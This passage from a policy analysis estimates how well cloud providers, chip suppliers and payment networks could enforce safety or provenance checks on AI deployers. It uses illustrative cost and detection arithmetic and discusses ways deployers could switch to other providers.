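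A glut would have the opposite effect. Many neoclouds have borrowed heavily to buy chips, and a company with idle chips and a loan payment due is unlikely to ask a paying customer many questions. Synergy expects mergers among the newcomers, which would leave customers fewer alternative hosts, but perhaps only after a period in which the weakest companies accept any customer.

### When a deployer would leave

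A deployer that wants to keep its product running would leave a cloud company when

cost of complying > extra price elsewhere + cost of moving

Suppose the tenancy firm rents one H100, which is plenty for its model, and compare it with a company that rents 1,000 of them for training. Both pay $2.74 an hour. The other assumptions are illustrative:

- The firm would pay $3.53 an hour elsewhere. This was the typical advertised price in October, and probably overstates the difference, since customers can often negotiate.
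- The training company would find the same hourly price, but its costs would rise by 10% because of more failures and lost time.
- Moving data out costs 10 cents a gigabyte. The firm has 15 gigabytes and the training company has 10,000 gigabytes for every chip.
- The firm needs two days of an engineer's time at $800 a day. The training company's chips produce nothing for two weeks while its engineers set up the new cluster.

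| | Tenancy firm, 1 chip | Training company, 1,000 chips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extra cost elsewhere in the first year | $6,900 | $2.4 million |
| Moving the data | $1.50 | $1 million |
| Setting up | $1,600 | $0.9 million |
| Leaving costs about | $8,500 | $4.3 million |

The 10% is the middle of a range from *How Much Do GPU Clusters Really Cost?* (Nanos, Shan and Cheang, 2026), which compared highly rated clouds with lesser ones at the same price per chip. The better clouds saved 5–15% on large training jobs, but almost nothing for a model that runs on a single machine, because software can send requests to another machine when one fails. The paper also reports that getting the network between chips to perform well on AWS can take several engineers weeks or months. The tenancy firm has no such network to tune, and moving to a host at its present price would cost it only about $1,600.

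Suppose that complying requires a $20,000 outside audit. The training company would readily pay, but the tenancy firm would leave. Most of an audit's cost is the same for customers of any size, while the cost of leaving grows with the number of chips, so a cloud company has more leverage over customers with larger workloads. This supports the decision by Egan and Heim, and later by Heim and colleagues, to focus on frontier training, where few companies could supply a replacement cluster at any price.

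Long contracts add to the leverage over large customers. Nanos and colleagues spread setup costs over terms of three months to three years, and a customer that leaves early may still owe the rent. But a large customer with a negotiated contract could probably resist a new condition until renewal, which a small customer on standard terms can't do.

A cheaper check changes the result for honest small firms. If the tenancy firm could sign its files for free and have an auditor run a standard test for $500, it would comply rather than spend $1,600 on moving. A lower price wouldn't change anything for a firm that can't pass, because complying would put it out of business. The nudify sites in the July 2025 study earned an average of up to about $420,000 a year each, so their operators would pay far more than $8,500 to avoid a test that shows what their services do.

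### How many deployments a refusal would stop

A second model estimates how much non-compliance a group of cloud companies could stop:

share stopped = share hosted by participating companies × share they detect × share that doesn't relocate

Suppose the participating companies host 65% of non-compliant deployments, detect 80% of those, and half of the deployers they refuse give up or comply instead of moving. These numbers are illustrative, though the first is close to the combined market share of AWS, Azure and Google Cloud. Then

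0.65 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.26

so about a quarter of non-compliant deployments stop.

On a network that nobody can easily leave, every user depends on the participating companies and perhaps 5% find a way around a refusal. With the same detection rate,

1.00 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76

This is almost three times as much, although the network is no better at spotting violations. The higher figure applies to phone carriers that the FCC removes from its database, but not to a scam caller, who can go to another carrier.

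For small deployers, an 80% detection rate is optimistic except in managed model services. If companies renting out bare machines caught only 20%, the share stopped would fall to 6.5% (0.65 × 0.2 × 0.5).

The last term, the share of refused deployers who can't find another host, depends on the market for chips. If a shortage raises it to 70%, the result rises from 26% to 36%. If a glut lowers it to 30%, the result falls to 16%. A requirement could become less effective within a year or two even if the rules and the technology stay the same.

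The model also counts every deployment equally, which makes the result look better than it is. Hobbyists and small firms with incomplete paperwork are the most likely to give up, while deployers making money from something harmful are the most likely to move. If the 26% consists mainly of undocumented but harmless models, harm falls by much less than 26%.

### Extending the requirement to neoclouds through chip suppliers

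Many of the exits run on Nvidia's chips. Suppose Nvidia made a provenance or safety check a condition of supply, and this raised the participating companies' share to 90%. Refused deployers would also have fewer hosts to choose from, so perhaps 60% would fail to relocate:

0.90 × 0.8 × 0.6 ≈ 0.43

This is a large improvement, and would need far fewer agreements than persuading a few hundred neoclouds one at a time.

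Nvidia doesn't supply everyone, though. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds around 25% of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of that consists of its own chips, TPUs. Google might choose to take part, but Nvidia couldn't force it to. Google also now sells TPU systems to other data-center operators, according to TelecomTV, so a neocloud that disliked Nvidia's terms could buy from Google instead. A government could close this gap by imposing the same duty on every chip supplier, much as the November export rule does for advanced chips.

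The supplier's threat also applies only to future chips. Asianet Newsable reports that even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent in October than in January. A host with many A100s can keep serving small models for years without ordering anything from Nvidia. Nvidia has even less leverage over the consumer cards on Salad, because their owners bought them in shops.

### An agreement between countries

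If American cloud companies had to check deployers and foreign ones didn't, a deployer could switch to a foreign provider in an afternoon. Heim and colleagues say the success of their scheme depends on many countries adopting it. They also warn that oversight could make US cloud companies less attractive abroad, including to foreign governments, and suggest that industry standards protecting customers' privacy might help preserve trust.

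An agreement about frontier training needs only the countries that host the largest clusters, while one about small deployers needs nearly every country with a usable data center, and each of them could gain business by staying out. In the census by Lehdonvirta and colleagues, China had 27 of the 101 cloud regions with AI chips, more than the US. China already registers AI services, but its tests include political content. The US and the EU seem very unlikely to accept a Chinese filing as proof of safety, and China seems just as unlikely to accept theirs.

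Lehdonvirta and colleagues point out that a state can most easily impose its rules on computers in its own territory, and that trying to impose them elsewhere can cause disputes with other states. If an agreement failed, a government could order its internet companies to block unapproved foreign services. China does this, but it is much more drastic than a check at a cloud company.

Honest firms would find it harder than dishonest ones to switch to a foreign host. European data-protection law restricts sending personal data to many countries, so a Dutch tenancy firm that obeyed it might have to stay with a European host and accept the check. A firm willing to evade the check would probably ignore the data-protection law too.

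### Rewarding firms that provide evidence

A cloud company could also serve everyone but give better terms to deployers that can prove where their model came from or that it passed a test. Nvidia already does something similar for neoclouds that are its official partners.

One H100 at $2.74 an hour costs about $24,000 a year. A 5% discount would be worth $1,200, more than enough to pay for the $500 test in the earlier example. During a shortage, a place near the front of the queue might be worth more than the discount.

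Rewards avoid much of the harm that refusals can cause. A hobbyist whose model has no documented parent would pay the normal price and keep working, and a firm flagged by mistake would lose $1,200 but keep its service. A cloud company acting alone would also have little risk of losing customers to a competitor that didn't check, because it wouldn't turn anyone away.

But a reward would directly stop almost no harmful services, because their operators would pay the full price. In the second model, the share stopped would be close to zero. A reward could still make a later requirement less harmful, because by then most honest firms would have the evidence and auditors would have practice in producing it. It would also give dishonest firms a reason to submit false evidence, so a reward, like a refusal, would need attestation.

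### Checking at the app store or the card network

An app store or card network still has leverage over a deployer that moves to another host. It could also check a firm that runs the model on its own workstation, which no cloud company or chip supplier could do.

App stores and card networks know even less about the model than a cloud company does, so they would need someone else to issue a number or certificate they could look up, as the regulator does in China. App stores also do not cover services that run only on a website, and card networks do not cover those that are free or, like Civitai's adult images, paid for in other ways.

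Suppose 60% of non-compliant services depend on cards, the card companies detect 60% of those, and 70% of the ones they cut off can't replace the income. Then 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.7 ≈ 0.25, about the same as for the cloud companies. Again the numbers are only illustrative. If the two checks worked independently, the share stopped by at least one of them would be

1 − (0.74 × 0.75) ≈ 0.45

In practice the checks would overlap. An operator who has prepared a second host has probably also thought about how to get paid, so the combined figure would be lower for the services that matter most. The checks would work better if cloud and payment companies shared information. A cloud company that caught a harmful service could report it to the payment companies, and the operator would then need a new processor as well as a new server. But a mistaken report would also do more damage, because an honest firm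 could lose both its servers and its income at once.
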